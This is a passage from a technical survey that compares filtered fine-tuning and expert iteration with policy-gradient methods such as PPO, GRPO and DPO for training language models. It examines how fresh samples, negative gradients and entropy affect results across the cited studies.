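| Correction for stale samples | yes, in RAFT++ | no | no |

The largest difference is how often the responses are resampled. RAFT++ drew new responses from the current policy at every iteration. The one-round filter trained only on the starting model's responses, so it couldn't benefit from what the policy learned during training. Resampling just twice closed part of the gap, which suggests that more frequent resampling would close more. Chaudhry did not try a filter that resamples at every step, and says the results therefore do not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues.

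The number of problems matters too. After 100 iterations, RAFT++ had drawn about 102,000 prompts, less than an eighth of the collection, so few problems had come up many times. The one-round filter had an average of 91 correct solutions to each of its 73 problems and trained on them four times. Beyond some point, training on another correct solution to a familiar problem does little to help the model solve new ones.

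Easy problems made this worse. About a third of the problems in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions, or 7.5%. Since GRPO's gain came mainly from hard problems, training on so few solutions to them was a poor substitute for GRPO. Refreshing the samples would help here too, because the policy would solve hard problems more often as it improved. Limiting the number of solutions per problem, as Singh and colleagues did in ReST-EM with a limit of 10, would help even without new samples. Chaudhry names this as one way the study may understate what filtering can do.

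Some of the disagreement also comes from how the studies measure accuracy. Xiong and colleagues report sampled accuracy, which any method can raise by making the model's output more consistent. In Chaudhry's study, one round of filtering achieves 26% of GRPO's improvement over the starting model in sampled accuracy, and three rounds achieve 47%. For greedy accuracy, the figures are zero and 27%. Comparing the studies on sampled accuracy alone reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

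The 30% that three rounds recovered is a rough figure. The three-round model also trained on more solutions and took more steps than the one-round model, so fresher samples may not account for all of the improvement, and the 3.2 points are not much larger than the difference between machines. The other 70% combines the effects of learning from failures, comparing responses within a group, refreshing samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate and more solutions. Chaudhry doesn't separate these effects, so the 70% can't be attributed to the negative gradient alone.

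Together, the two studies suggest that a filter can come close to GRPO when it keeps sampling from the current policy and has many problems to work on. It can fall far short when it has only one batch of samples and a small set of problems.

### One attempt or the best of many

The better method can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their comparison is useful because both methods started from the same model, which had already been through two rounds of expert iteration.

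In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote four shorter versions of each proof in a set of about 145,000. It then trained on the shortest valid version if that was at least 20% shorter than the original. The reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO. The reward for a valid proof was the fraction by which it was shorter than the original, and invalid proofs received zero. This reward is graded, unlike the right-or-wrong rewards in the mathematics studies.

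The table gives the average reduction in length on two sets of competition problems. An invalid attempt counts as no reduction.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| A third round | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning instead | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

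With one attempt, the third round of expert iteration gained 3.9 points on miniF2F and reinforcement learning gained 18.5. With the best of 32 attempts, expert iteration was ahead on both miniF2F and PutnamBench, and reinforcement learning left the model worse than before on PutnamBench. Reinforcement learning had made a typical attempt much better without improving the best ones, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. Their strongest results came from using the expert iteration model to sample many versions of a proof, keeping the shortest and repeating the process.

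The size of the single-attempt gap depends partly on how long each method trained, since one more round of expert iteration isn't necessarily equivalent to a full run of reinforcement learning. The reversal is harder to explain by training length, because more training of the same kind would have had to improve one measure and worsen the other.

This also complicates the account of entropy in the mathematics experiments, where the filtered method lost variety faster than GRPO. Here, reinforcement learning lost more variety than filtering. Expert iteration drew new samples only once per round and kept only substantial improvements, whereas RAFT++ trained on every correct response at every iteration. Evidently, how quickly a method narrows the policy depends on more than whether it trains on failed responses.

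### A case where policy gradients made the policy worse

In some settings a policy gradient does harm. *HexIt* (Narayanan and Persson, 2026) trained a network to divide solid shapes into blocks with six four-sided faces, which engineers often prefer for simulations. The network is not a language model and has only about 460,000 parameters, but its task resembles hard reasoning in some ways. A solution typically takes more than 100 decisions, a program can check it only at the end, and a policy that chooses at random never finds one.

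Narayanan and Persson first trained the network to imitate solutions constructed by hand-written rules, then improved it by expert iteration. On large shapes with bevelled edges, expert iteration raised the share solved within 20 attempts from 20.3% to 35.5%. The new solutions seem to have mattered more than the extra training, because the network's validation score barely moved when they gave it the same number of further updates on the first round's solutions.

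A smaller experiment tested other update methods, all starting from the same imitation policy. Each ran for three iterations on 64 shapes, with 1,024 attempts per iteration. POPO trains only on successful attempts and limits how far the policy moves. VinePPO is a version of PPO that judges a partial solution by completing it several times. The table gives results on shapes outside the training set.

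| Update | Solved per attempt (%) | Solved within 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 51.3 | 94.4 |
| POPO, equal weights | 47.4 | 94.3 |
| POPO, weighted by probability | 50.0 | 90.6 |
| PPO | 35.4 | 87.0 |
| GRPO | 39.8 | 86.3 |
| VinePPO | 27.1 | 79.8 |

The three policy gradient methods in the table ended an iteration's updates once the policy had moved too far. This safeguard stopped every iteration after 20 of the planned 1,000 updates. Without it, PPO and GRPO collapsed. By the third iteration, 5 of GRPO's 1,024 training attempts succeeded, compared with 339 for the starting policy.

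This doesn't show that negative gradients caused the damage, because the methods also had different rewards. POPO required only a record of which attempts had succeeded. The policy gradient methods got a reward for every move, based partly on how regular the shape's blocks were, but any solution has to make the blocks much less regular along the way. Narayanan and Persson think this reward and the rarity of success are the likely causes. They also did not tune the settings for this experiment.

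Training on successes alone was safer here, but it didn't improve the policy on new shapes. Full expert iteration did, but it used 12,000 training shapes instead of 64, and Narayanan and Persson did not run it under the same limits. A policy gradient with a simple success reward might also have done better with 12,000 shapes.

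## What fresh samples and negative gradients each contribute

When expert iteration does worse than PPO, the cause could be that it refreshes its samples less often or that it never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. Most comparisons so far change both factors at once. Tajwar and colleagues varied them separately, using one training procedure whose settings turn it into PPO, REINFORCE, best-of-$n$ training, reward-weighted regression or DPO.

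### Tasks with likely and unlikely targets

The procedure draws a batch of responses from the policy, divides it into mini-batches and takes a gradient step on each. When the batch and mini-batch sizes are both 64, every step uses samples from the current policy. With a batch of 256, the last of the four steps uses samples from a policy three steps old. Changing the batch size therefore changes how fresh the samples are without changing the loss. The procedure can also take several steps on the same samples.

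Tajwar and colleagues expected the value of fresh samples and negative gradients to depend on how often the starting model already gives good responses, so they built some tasks where it often does and others where it rarely does.

The simplest is a bandit problem, in which the policy makes a choice and immediately receives a reward. A prompt is one token, a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of a score for each token. The starting policy favours tokens numbered around 15. In one version the score peaks at token 20, close to what the policy already prefers. In the other it peaks at token 70:

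$$R(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

Under the starting distribution, token 20 is about eight times as likely as token 70, so a response of ten token 20s is about a billion times as likely as a response of ten token 70s.

Three further tasks use a real language model and a learned reward model, but the preferences behind the reward follow a simple rule about length, so the researchers can measure the true objective as well as the reward model's score. In Min Length, shorter is always better, so the ideal is an empty response, which the starting model almost never gives. In Mode Length, the best length is 203, the average in the data. Skew Length has the same goal as Min Length, but 95% of the responses in the preference data are cut to a short random length, so the reward model learns mostly from text unlike the starting model's.

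The most realistic task uses AlpacaFarm's instructions. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, generated two responses to each instruction, and AlpacaFarm's own reward model selected the better one in place of human raters. The same "gold" model, rather than people, scored the results, so improvement here means a higher score from that model.

### What more frequent sampling does

In the bandit, best-of-$n$ training learned faster and reached a higher reward when it drew its samples in frequent small batches than when it drew the same number in large ones. Stale samples slowed learning badly when the peak was at token 70 but did much less harm when it was at token 20. This makes sense, since a policy that rarely produces the best tokens has to move part of the way towards them before its samples contain much worth imitating.

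PPO showed the same pattern on the length tasks. In Min Length, batches of 64 and 128 raised the reward model's score faster than batches of 192 and 256, and smaller batches gave shorter responses. The gaps were wider in Skew Length. In Mode Length, batch size made no significant difference. Reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE behaved similarly, apart from some unstable runs. On AlpacaFarm, both methods got lower gold scores as batch size grew.

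Reward-weighted regression is the most relevant of these methods to the ablation because it has no negative gradient, and fresh samples still helped it. The fresh samples required no new human judgements, since the reward model that scored them was trained on the same comparisons that the offline methods used.

Reusing samples is different from letting them go stale. In Min Length, taking two steps on each sample instead of one improved best-of-$n$ training for a given number of samples, but taking many more hurt it. PPO did about as well with eight steps as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its correction for old samples. Best-of-$n$ training has no such correction, so further steps pull the policy back towards the older version that generated the samples. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues improved RAFT by adding the probability ratio and clipping.

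### What a negative term does

To test the negative gradient by itself, Tajwar and colleagues gave several methods a fixed set of bandit samples. One was plain best-of-$n$ training, and another was the same method with a penalty on the nine losing responses out of ten:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \beta \sum_{y_j \neq y_{\text{best}}} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, usually 1. Because this loss has no minimum, the researchers penalised a losing response only while its probability was above a threshold.

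The negative term made best-of-$n$ training substantially better with either reward peak and brought it close to IPO, the study's contrastive method in the bandit. The term also moved the policy further from its starting point. This is the study's cleanest test of a negative gradient because the two versions differ only in that term, but it covers only a toy problem with an exact reward and no fresh samples.

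The language-model experiments compare DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. DPO did much better in Min Length and Skew Length, and about the same in Mode Length. It also gained more gold reward on AlpacaFarm and, with Mistral-7B as the policy, on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset of responses from various strong models. Both methods train on the same pairs, but DPO also measures probabilities relative to a reference model, so its lead may not come entirely from the rejected responses.

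The negative gradient sometimes made even the preferred response less likely. On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses in a pair, the rejected one more so, while fine-tuning on the preferred response raised the likelihood of both. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended.

Tajwar and colleagues think the difference comes partly from how similar the two responses are. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, lowering the loser's log-probability changes the winner's in proportion to $-S_w \cdot S_l$. When the responses are similar, their gradients point in similar directions, so the dot product is positive and the winner's log-probability falls too. AlpacaFarm's pairs came from one small model, while a pair in UltraFeedback might contain one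 response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either.

### Whether the benefits add

The table gives results for methods with one or both factors. The bandit column is the average reward with the peak at token 70 (higher is better), and the other two are response lengths (lower is better).

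| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | no | yes | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | yes | no | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

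On-policy DPO samples several responses from the current policy, ranks them with the reward model, and applies the DPO loss to a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked response. It was best or joint best on every task, and Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh samples and negative gradients complement each other.

The bandit supports this most clearly, since each method with only one factor does worse than either method with both. In Min Length, offline DPO had already reached a length of 1, so fresh samples could only save time (0.4 hours instead of 1.3). In Skew Length, PPO did no better than reward-weighted regression, although only PPO has a negative gradient. The large errors would hide any smaller difference. A negative gradient seems to help more in DPO's form, which contrasts two responses directly, than in PPO's. This may be partly because the PPO training runs drew only one response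 per prompt.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain both factors by distinguishing mode-covering from mode-seeking objectives, where a *mode* is a peak of a probability distribution. A *mode-covering* objective pushes the model to give probability to every response that is likely under the target distribution, while a *mode-seeking* one pushes it to concentrate first on a few of them. Supervised learning on a fixed set of winners is mode-covering because it minimises the forward KL divergence. RLHF's objective is mode-seeking because it amounts to minimising the backward KL divergence from its ideal policy.

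Suppose a policy $p$ gives a bad response A with probability 0.80 and two equally good responses, B and C, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. The target $q$ gives A a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.49. If every response has its own logit, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of response $i$ by

$$\eta\,(q_i - p_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta\, p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

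for the forward and backward divergence respectively. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities change as follows.

| | A (bad) | B (good) | C (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Forward, 1 step | 0.560 | 0.322 | 0.119 |
| Backward, 1 step | 0.515 | 0.391 | 0.094 |
| Forward, 3 steps | 0.266 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| Backward, 3 steps | 0.129 | 0.732 | 0.139 |
| Target | 0.020 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

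The forward divergence pushes hardest on C because C is furthest below its target. The backward divergence multiplies each push by the response's current probability, so it favours B. After three steps, it leaves half as much probability on the bad response as the forward divergence does, but B is five times as likely as C.

Here, training on either divergence would eventually bring the model exactly to the target, but by different routes. The route matters because language-model training usually stops well before it converges. Textbook accounts usually contrast the two divergences when the model can't match the target, so that training ends in different places.

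A negative gradient is mode-seeking in a looser sense. It moves probability from a bad response mainly to whatever is already likely, as in the earlier softmax example, but it doesn't minimise the backward divergence.

The source of the samples can change the kind of objective that training on filtered samples optimizes. If the model takes one gradient step on each fresh batch, the average update is a policy gradient, and Tajwar and colleagues class this kind of training as mode-seeking. If the model is trained to convergence on one fixed batch, the objective is mode-covering. Expert iteration falls somewhere between the two, closer to the policy gradient when its rounds are short. So refreshing the samples can supply some of what a negative gradient would, at least on average.

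Fresh samples and a negative gradient may both be unnecessary if the starting model already produces the highest-reward responses often. Supervised learning on a fixed set of good responses can then work well, as it did in Mode Length. Fresh samples become useful when the best responses are rare, and if the preference data also differ from what the model writes, a negative gradient helps too. Chaudhry's results fit this pattern, since GRPO's lead over filtering came mostly from problems that the starting model seldom solved.

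For human preferences, one usually can't tell in advance where the best responses lie. Tajwar and colleagues point out that annotators tend to favour much longer responses, which suggests that the reward often peaks away from the starting model's usual output.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Drawing new samples after every update is slow, so it helps to know how many updates a method can go without them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DPO. A copy of the model wrote the responses, and the researchers synced its weights with the model being trained after every $s$ updates. With $s=1$ training is fully online, and with $s=\infty$ it is ordinary offline DPO.

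All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a checker judged the answers, and DPO trained on a random correct response paired with a random wrong one. For general instructions, the learned reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the instruction-following results in the last two columns below. AlpacaEval corrects its win rate for length.

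| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

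Every DPO run used a negative gradient, so the differences among them come from how fresh the samples were. Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain in mathematics (56% on Math500 and 44% on NuminaMath). With the reward model, it achieved 24% of the gain on AlpacaEval and 46% on Arena-Hard, so the negative gradient alone was not enough to match online DPO.

But the samples did not have to be very fresh. In mathematics, waiting 100 updates did not measurably hurt performance. With the reward model, waiting ten updates lowered the AlpacaEval score only a little. It seemed to lower the Arena-Hard score by 7 points, but the same two models scored within a point of each other under a second judge, an older GPT-4 model.

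The longer interval may have failed with the reward model because there were only 1,000 training prompts. Training went through all of them in 32 updates, so with an interval of 100 it would have made about three passes before any refresh. The mathematics runs drew on a pool of more than 250,000 problems. Lanchantin and colleagues say only that an interval of 100 was too unstable with their instruction-following settings.

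For expert iteration, this suggests that the number of updates in a round matters more than whether the method is called online or offline. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates is much more frequent than running a few long rounds, such as the three Chaudhry used to recover 30% of GRPO's lead. Filtering may also need fresher samples than DPO does, because DPO's loss compares each response with a reference model and weakens once the gap is wide enough, while plain supervised learning keeps pulling the policy towards the old samples.

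### Training on successes only and on failures only

Tajwar's experiments added a negative gradient to methods that already make good responses more likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues separated the two signals. They trained one model only on its correct responses and another only on its wrong ones, and compared both with PPO and GRPO.

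The training data were the 7,500 problems in MATH, and a checker gave each response a reward of +1 or −1. Each batch contained eight fresh responses to each of 1,024 problems. The successes-only method used PPO's probability ratio and clipping, which makes it almost the same as RAFT++. The failures-only method used the same ratio and clipping with the sign reversed.

The table gives pass@$k$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, estimated from 256 responses per problem. AIME 2025 is a set of difficult competition problems.

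| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 30.9 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 37.3 |
| Both, successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 40.5 |

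When the model had one attempt per problem, every method helped. Training only on successes achieved 83% of GRPO's gain on MATH and did slightly better than GRPO on AIME. Training only on failures achieved 95% of GRPO's gain on MATH, although it never directly raised the probability of a correct response.

The two methods' results diverged with more attempts. On MATH, the successes-only model already solved fewer problems than the untrained model at four attempts per problem. After 256 attempts, it had failed to solve 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. The failures-only model could still solve the full range of problems that the untrained model could. The MATH figures are more reliable than those for AIME, which has only 30 problems.

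Results for the second model, Qwen3-4B, are harder to reconcile with the near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found between RAFT++ and GRPO. This model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. GRPO and failures-only training both raised its pass@1 on MATH to about 94%, close to the 94.5% the model scores with thinking on. Successes-only training did not improve pass@1.

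Fresh samples, the ratio and clipping were therefore not enough in this case, and the whole gain depended on training on the failures. But the case is unusual, because the model already had a much better way of solving the problems that it didn't use by default. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training only on successes strengthened the default, which was right often enough to earn rewards.

### How penalising failures preserves variety

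The entropy measurements agree with the pass@$k$ results. During training on MATH, entropy fell quickly under successes-only training, stayed near its starting level under failures-only training, and fell more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues trace this to how an update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Raising the probability of a sampled token lowers that of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. When the update instead lowers the sampled token's probability, it preserves the model's existing ranking of the alternatives. An entropy bonus, a common way to encourage variety, lacks this property because it pushes the whole distribution towards uniform and can raise a token's probability merely because the token is unlikely.

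The push on a token's logit is also proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push on a token with probability 0.5. Many tokens in a wrong solution are nearly certain, such as the rest of a word or a routine bit of grammar, so a penalty mostly preserves the model's basic command of language.

These properties don't fully explain the difference in entropy. With fresh samples, raising the probability of successes and lowering the probability of failures move the policy in the same direction on average. Much of the difference may come from problems the model already solves every time. Failures-only training makes no update on these problems, while successes-only training raises the probability of every sampled response, and those updates cancel only on average.

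Suppose the model has two equally good ways to write a solution. If it writes the first, a step of the size used in the earlier softmax example changes the odds from 50:50 to about 62:38, making the first more likely to be sampled and reinforced again. Over many steps, the policy will probably come to favour one version heavily, for no reason related to the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeded on 63% of its attempts at MATH problems before training and on more as training went on, so a growing share of the successes-only updates would have just reinforced one good solution over another.

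A negative gradient does not guarantee variety. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy collapse in their mathematics runs under both GRPO and online DPO, even though both penalise wrong responses, and an entropy bonus did not easily prevent it. The collapse was milder with the reward model, possibly because graded rewards leave more to learn. The balance between rewarding successes and penalising failures seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by keeping both and giving successes a tenth of the usual weight (last row of the table).

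*EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for entropy on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B. Training on positive samples reduced entropy rapidly and shortened responses, while training on negative samples kept entropy higher and lengthened them. Scores also rose faster with negative samples. This is evidence that the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

### When failures-only training breaks down

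On problems that the model never solves, training only on failures lowers the probability of every sampled response without indicating a better one. It should therefore suit models that are already good at the task, as later experiments found.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared tasks on which the model was already strong with tasks on which it was weak. Where the model was strong, training on either successes or failures alone worked. Where it was weak, failures-only training brought no noticeable improvement, and successes-only training did consistently better on logic puzzles. Failures-only training still kept entropy high on those puzzles, so the extra exploration helped little.

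The starting model matters even among models of similar size. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the split on three models, with a checker:

- On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either half of the data raised the reward, but both together raised it faster and further.
- On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either half alone made reasoning worse, and only the combination improved it.
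- On Qwen3-8B-Base, neither half worked well alone. Successes-only training led the model to guess answers without reasoning, and the reward fell sharply before recovering. Failures-only training made the reward fluctuate without progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters.

The garbling shows why it is risky to move probability to "whatever else is likely". Each penalty takes probability from tokens the model favours and spreads it over the rest of the vocabulary. If nothing raises the probability of good tokens again, irrelevant ones gradually become likely enough to appear. The model's prior can guide where the probability goes for a while, but repeated penalties also weaken the prior.

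Training only on failures may not keep working, even where it works at first. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of steps. It did not decline this way when they also trained on down-weighted successes, which suggests that a small amount of positive training is enough to stabilise the method. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for at most 150 steps, monitors for runaway entropy, and evaluates the last checkpoint saved before it begins. Its results therefore show what such a method can achieve when training is stopped in time.

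The strong result on MATH holds, but it depends on the model. Penalising failures can produce most of reinforcement learning's gain when the model can already solve the problems, but this doesn't establish that failures are generally more useful for training than successes.

### Which failures to penalise

A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, so a method that lowers the probability of the whole solution penalises those steps too. Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tested whether a more precise penalty works better. They sampled wrong solutions from a supervised model, identified the critical steps, and applied DPO to individual steps rather than whole solutions.

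On GSM8K and MATH, penalising individual steps in wrong solutions matched supervised training on correct solutions alone with about eight times as much data. When the method simply paired correct solutions with wrong ones, results got worse as the number of synthetic problems grew. Wrong solutions could therefore help or hurt, depending on which parts the method penalised.

The eightfold figure suggests that the usual comparison between filtering and GRPO may understate how much a model can learn from failures. It isn't an estimate of what GRPO gains from its negative gradient, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

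The kind of mistake also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses taught a model substantially more than random wrong answers. It then trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning for use as negative examples. On-policy sampling provides some of this benefit without a separate model, because a policy's mistakes tend to become more plausible as it improves. Training on a fixed dataset keeps penalising errors that the policy may no longer make. Fresh samples and negative gradients could therefore support each other in this way too.

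With a learned reward model, it is not clear which responses are failures, which is why Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to checkers. A wrong answer stays wrong whatever else is in the batch, but subtracting a baseline from a graded score makes the sign depend on the other responses. In the earlier example about pens, response A3 had a score of 0.84 and an advantage of +0.10 because the wrong response, A4, scored so badly. If A4 had scored 0.90, A3's advantage would have been −0.08, and the same text would have counted as a negative sample. As an RLHF policy improves, training comes to penalise responses that it once reinforced, so RLHF has no fixed split between successes and failures.

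## What the comparison can show about causes

It is tempting to treat the gap between filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a measurement of what each part of RLHF contributes. The argument goes like this:

1. Filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ only in how they update the policy.
2. The researchers ran both methods equally well.
3. Each part of RLHF adds the same amount, whatever other parts are present.
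4. So the share of the gain that filtering recovers comes from the reward model and the model's own samples, and the rest comes from the policy gradient.

AlpacaFarm shows that attributing the whole gap between expert iteration and PPO to the policy gradient can be misleading. With human feedback, expert iteration recovered about 13% of PPO's gain, but best-of-16 sampling, which has no policy gradient, recovered about 62%. Much of expert iteration's shortfall therefore came from poor imitation of the best-of-16 outputs.

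A filtered method's score is therefore only a lower bound on what the parts it keeps can achieve. If the method scores below reinforcement learning, the cause could be the missing policy gradient or a failure of any of the three assumptions.

### Differences beyond the negative gradient

The most obvious other difference between the methods is how often they draw new samples. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) classes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as offline reinforcement learning because it trains on a fixed dataset collected in advance. The paper names the growing mismatch between the sampling policy and the trained policy as the main theoretical concern. On this view, comparing one round of filtering with PPO largely means comparing offline with online learning.

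The methods also weight successes differently, and the effect of this can be mistaken for an effect of the negative gradient. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) used MATH problems and a checker to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to do well when given several attempts. With 16 samples per problem in training, a STaR-style filter solved 55% of the test problems within 32 attempts, less than the 60% the model solved before this training. A method that learned from both successes and failures reached 60%. These two results alone don't show how much of the five-point difference between the methods comes from learning from failures and how much from weighting successes differently.

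But a successes-only version of their method also reached 60%. It multiplies the gradient of each success by

$$\frac{N p^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N}$$

where $p$ is the model's failure rate on the problem and $N$ is the number of attempts. For $N=16$, a success on a problem that the model fails 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.40, and a success on one that it fails half the time gets 0.0002. The method thus ignores problems that 16 attempts would almost certainly solve anyway. Reweighting the successes was enough to close the five-point gap without any negative gradient, although Chow and colleagues describe the successes-only version as mildly worse overall.

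### What it means to run both methods equally well

A filter that keeps the best of 16 responses discards the other 15, so it has to generate 16 times as many responses as PPO to train on the same number. If both methods generate the same number, PPO trains on 16 times as many. A comparison can therefore equalise the sampling or the training, but not both, and the choice affects what the result means. AlpacaFarm came close to equal training, while Chaudhry's follow-up experiments equalised the sampling.

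Another option is to give each method as much data as it can use and compare the best results. This separates a part of the algorithm that only speeds up learning from one that raises the final score. The comparison mostly takes compute when a checker scores the outputs, but it also needs human judgements when a reward model does, because the methods can over-optimize the reward model.

Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, because methods can differ in how much they optimise at the same divergence, as Gao and colleagues found.

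Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with one-round versions of RAFT and ReST, which both filtered samples using a learned reward model. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and another language model, PaLM 2-L, judged the results against reference summaries. RAFT won 53.8% of the time, ReST 34.4% and DPO 67.7%. The 19-point gap between RAFT and ReST was larger than the 14-point gap between RAFT and DPO.

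ReST's low score is probably weak evidence about filtering in general. Liu and colleagues took its threshold of 0.7 from the original ReST paper and applied it once, whereas the original method raises the threshold over several steps. Filtering would have looked much worse in a comparison with ReST alone than in one with RAFT.

### How the order of removal changes the credit

Even a perfectly fair comparison can't divide the credit if the parts interact. Suppose a filtered method with one batch of samples improves the win rate by 2 points over supervised fine-tuning. Refreshing the samples, adding a negative gradient, or doing both gives these invented results:

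| | One batch of samples | Refreshed samples |
|---|---|---|
| No negative gradient | +2 | +5 |
| Negative gradient | +4 | +10 |

The full method is at +10. Removing the negative gradient lowers this by 5 points, and then removing the refreshed samples lowers it by another 3. In the opposite order, removing the refreshed samples lowers it by 6 points, and then removing the negative gradient lowers it by 2. The negative gradient therefore adds 5 points if the samples are refreshed and 2 if they are not.

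The 3-point difference is the interaction between the two parts. It appears only when both are present, so it is counted toward whichever part is removed first. Averaging over the two orders of removal credits the negative gradient with 3.5 points and the refreshed samples with 4.5. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but no single experiment would measure either number.

Parts can also substitute for each other. If either part alone gave +9 and both together gave +10, removing either one would lower the gain by only 1 point. A researcher who tested each removal separately might conclude that neither part mattered, even though removing both would lower the gain by 8 points. Such substitution could well happen in practice, since frequent fresh samples can have some of the same effects as a negative gradient.

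An interaction can also appear on one scale but not another. In the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the reward difference from 0 to 1 increases the chance of winning by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 15. Two changes whose effects add exactly on the reward scale therefore seem to overlap when measured by win rate.

Measuring an interaction between two factors requires all four combinations. Tajwar and colleagues varied both factors and found evidence that the two complement each other, most clearly in a toy problem. Liu and colleagues' experiments nearly complete a similar table with a learned reward model. They trained T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on Reddit summaries and on dialogues from HH-RLHF. The figures are win rates against reference responses, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

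| Loss | Training responses | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (RAFT) | the model's own, best one chosen by the reward model | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO | existing pairs, labelled by people | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| DPO | the model's own, in pairs labelled by the reward model | 69.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing DPO with supervised learning on the winning response lowers performance by about 15 points on both tasks. Replacing the model's own samples with existing human-labelled pairs lowers it by 1 point on summaries and 16 on dialogue. The comparison doesn't include supervised learning on the preferred responses in the human-labelled pairs, so one can't tell how much the two losses overlap.

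The 15 points also can't be attributed to the negative gradient alone, because DPO trained on four pairs of responses per prompt and RAFT on a single winner. Human raters also disagreed with PaLM 2-L about whether using the model's own samples improved summaries. In a three-way comparison that included the researchers' new method, they chose the summaries from DPO on human-labelled pairs 21% of the time and those from DPO on the model's own samples only 10%. On dialogue, they agreed with PaLM 2-L that using the model's own samples was better.

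### What filtering and PPO have in common

Filtering and PPO both evaluate whole responses, and both use the reward model to score text that no person has read. Removing the policy gradient changes neither feature, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the results.

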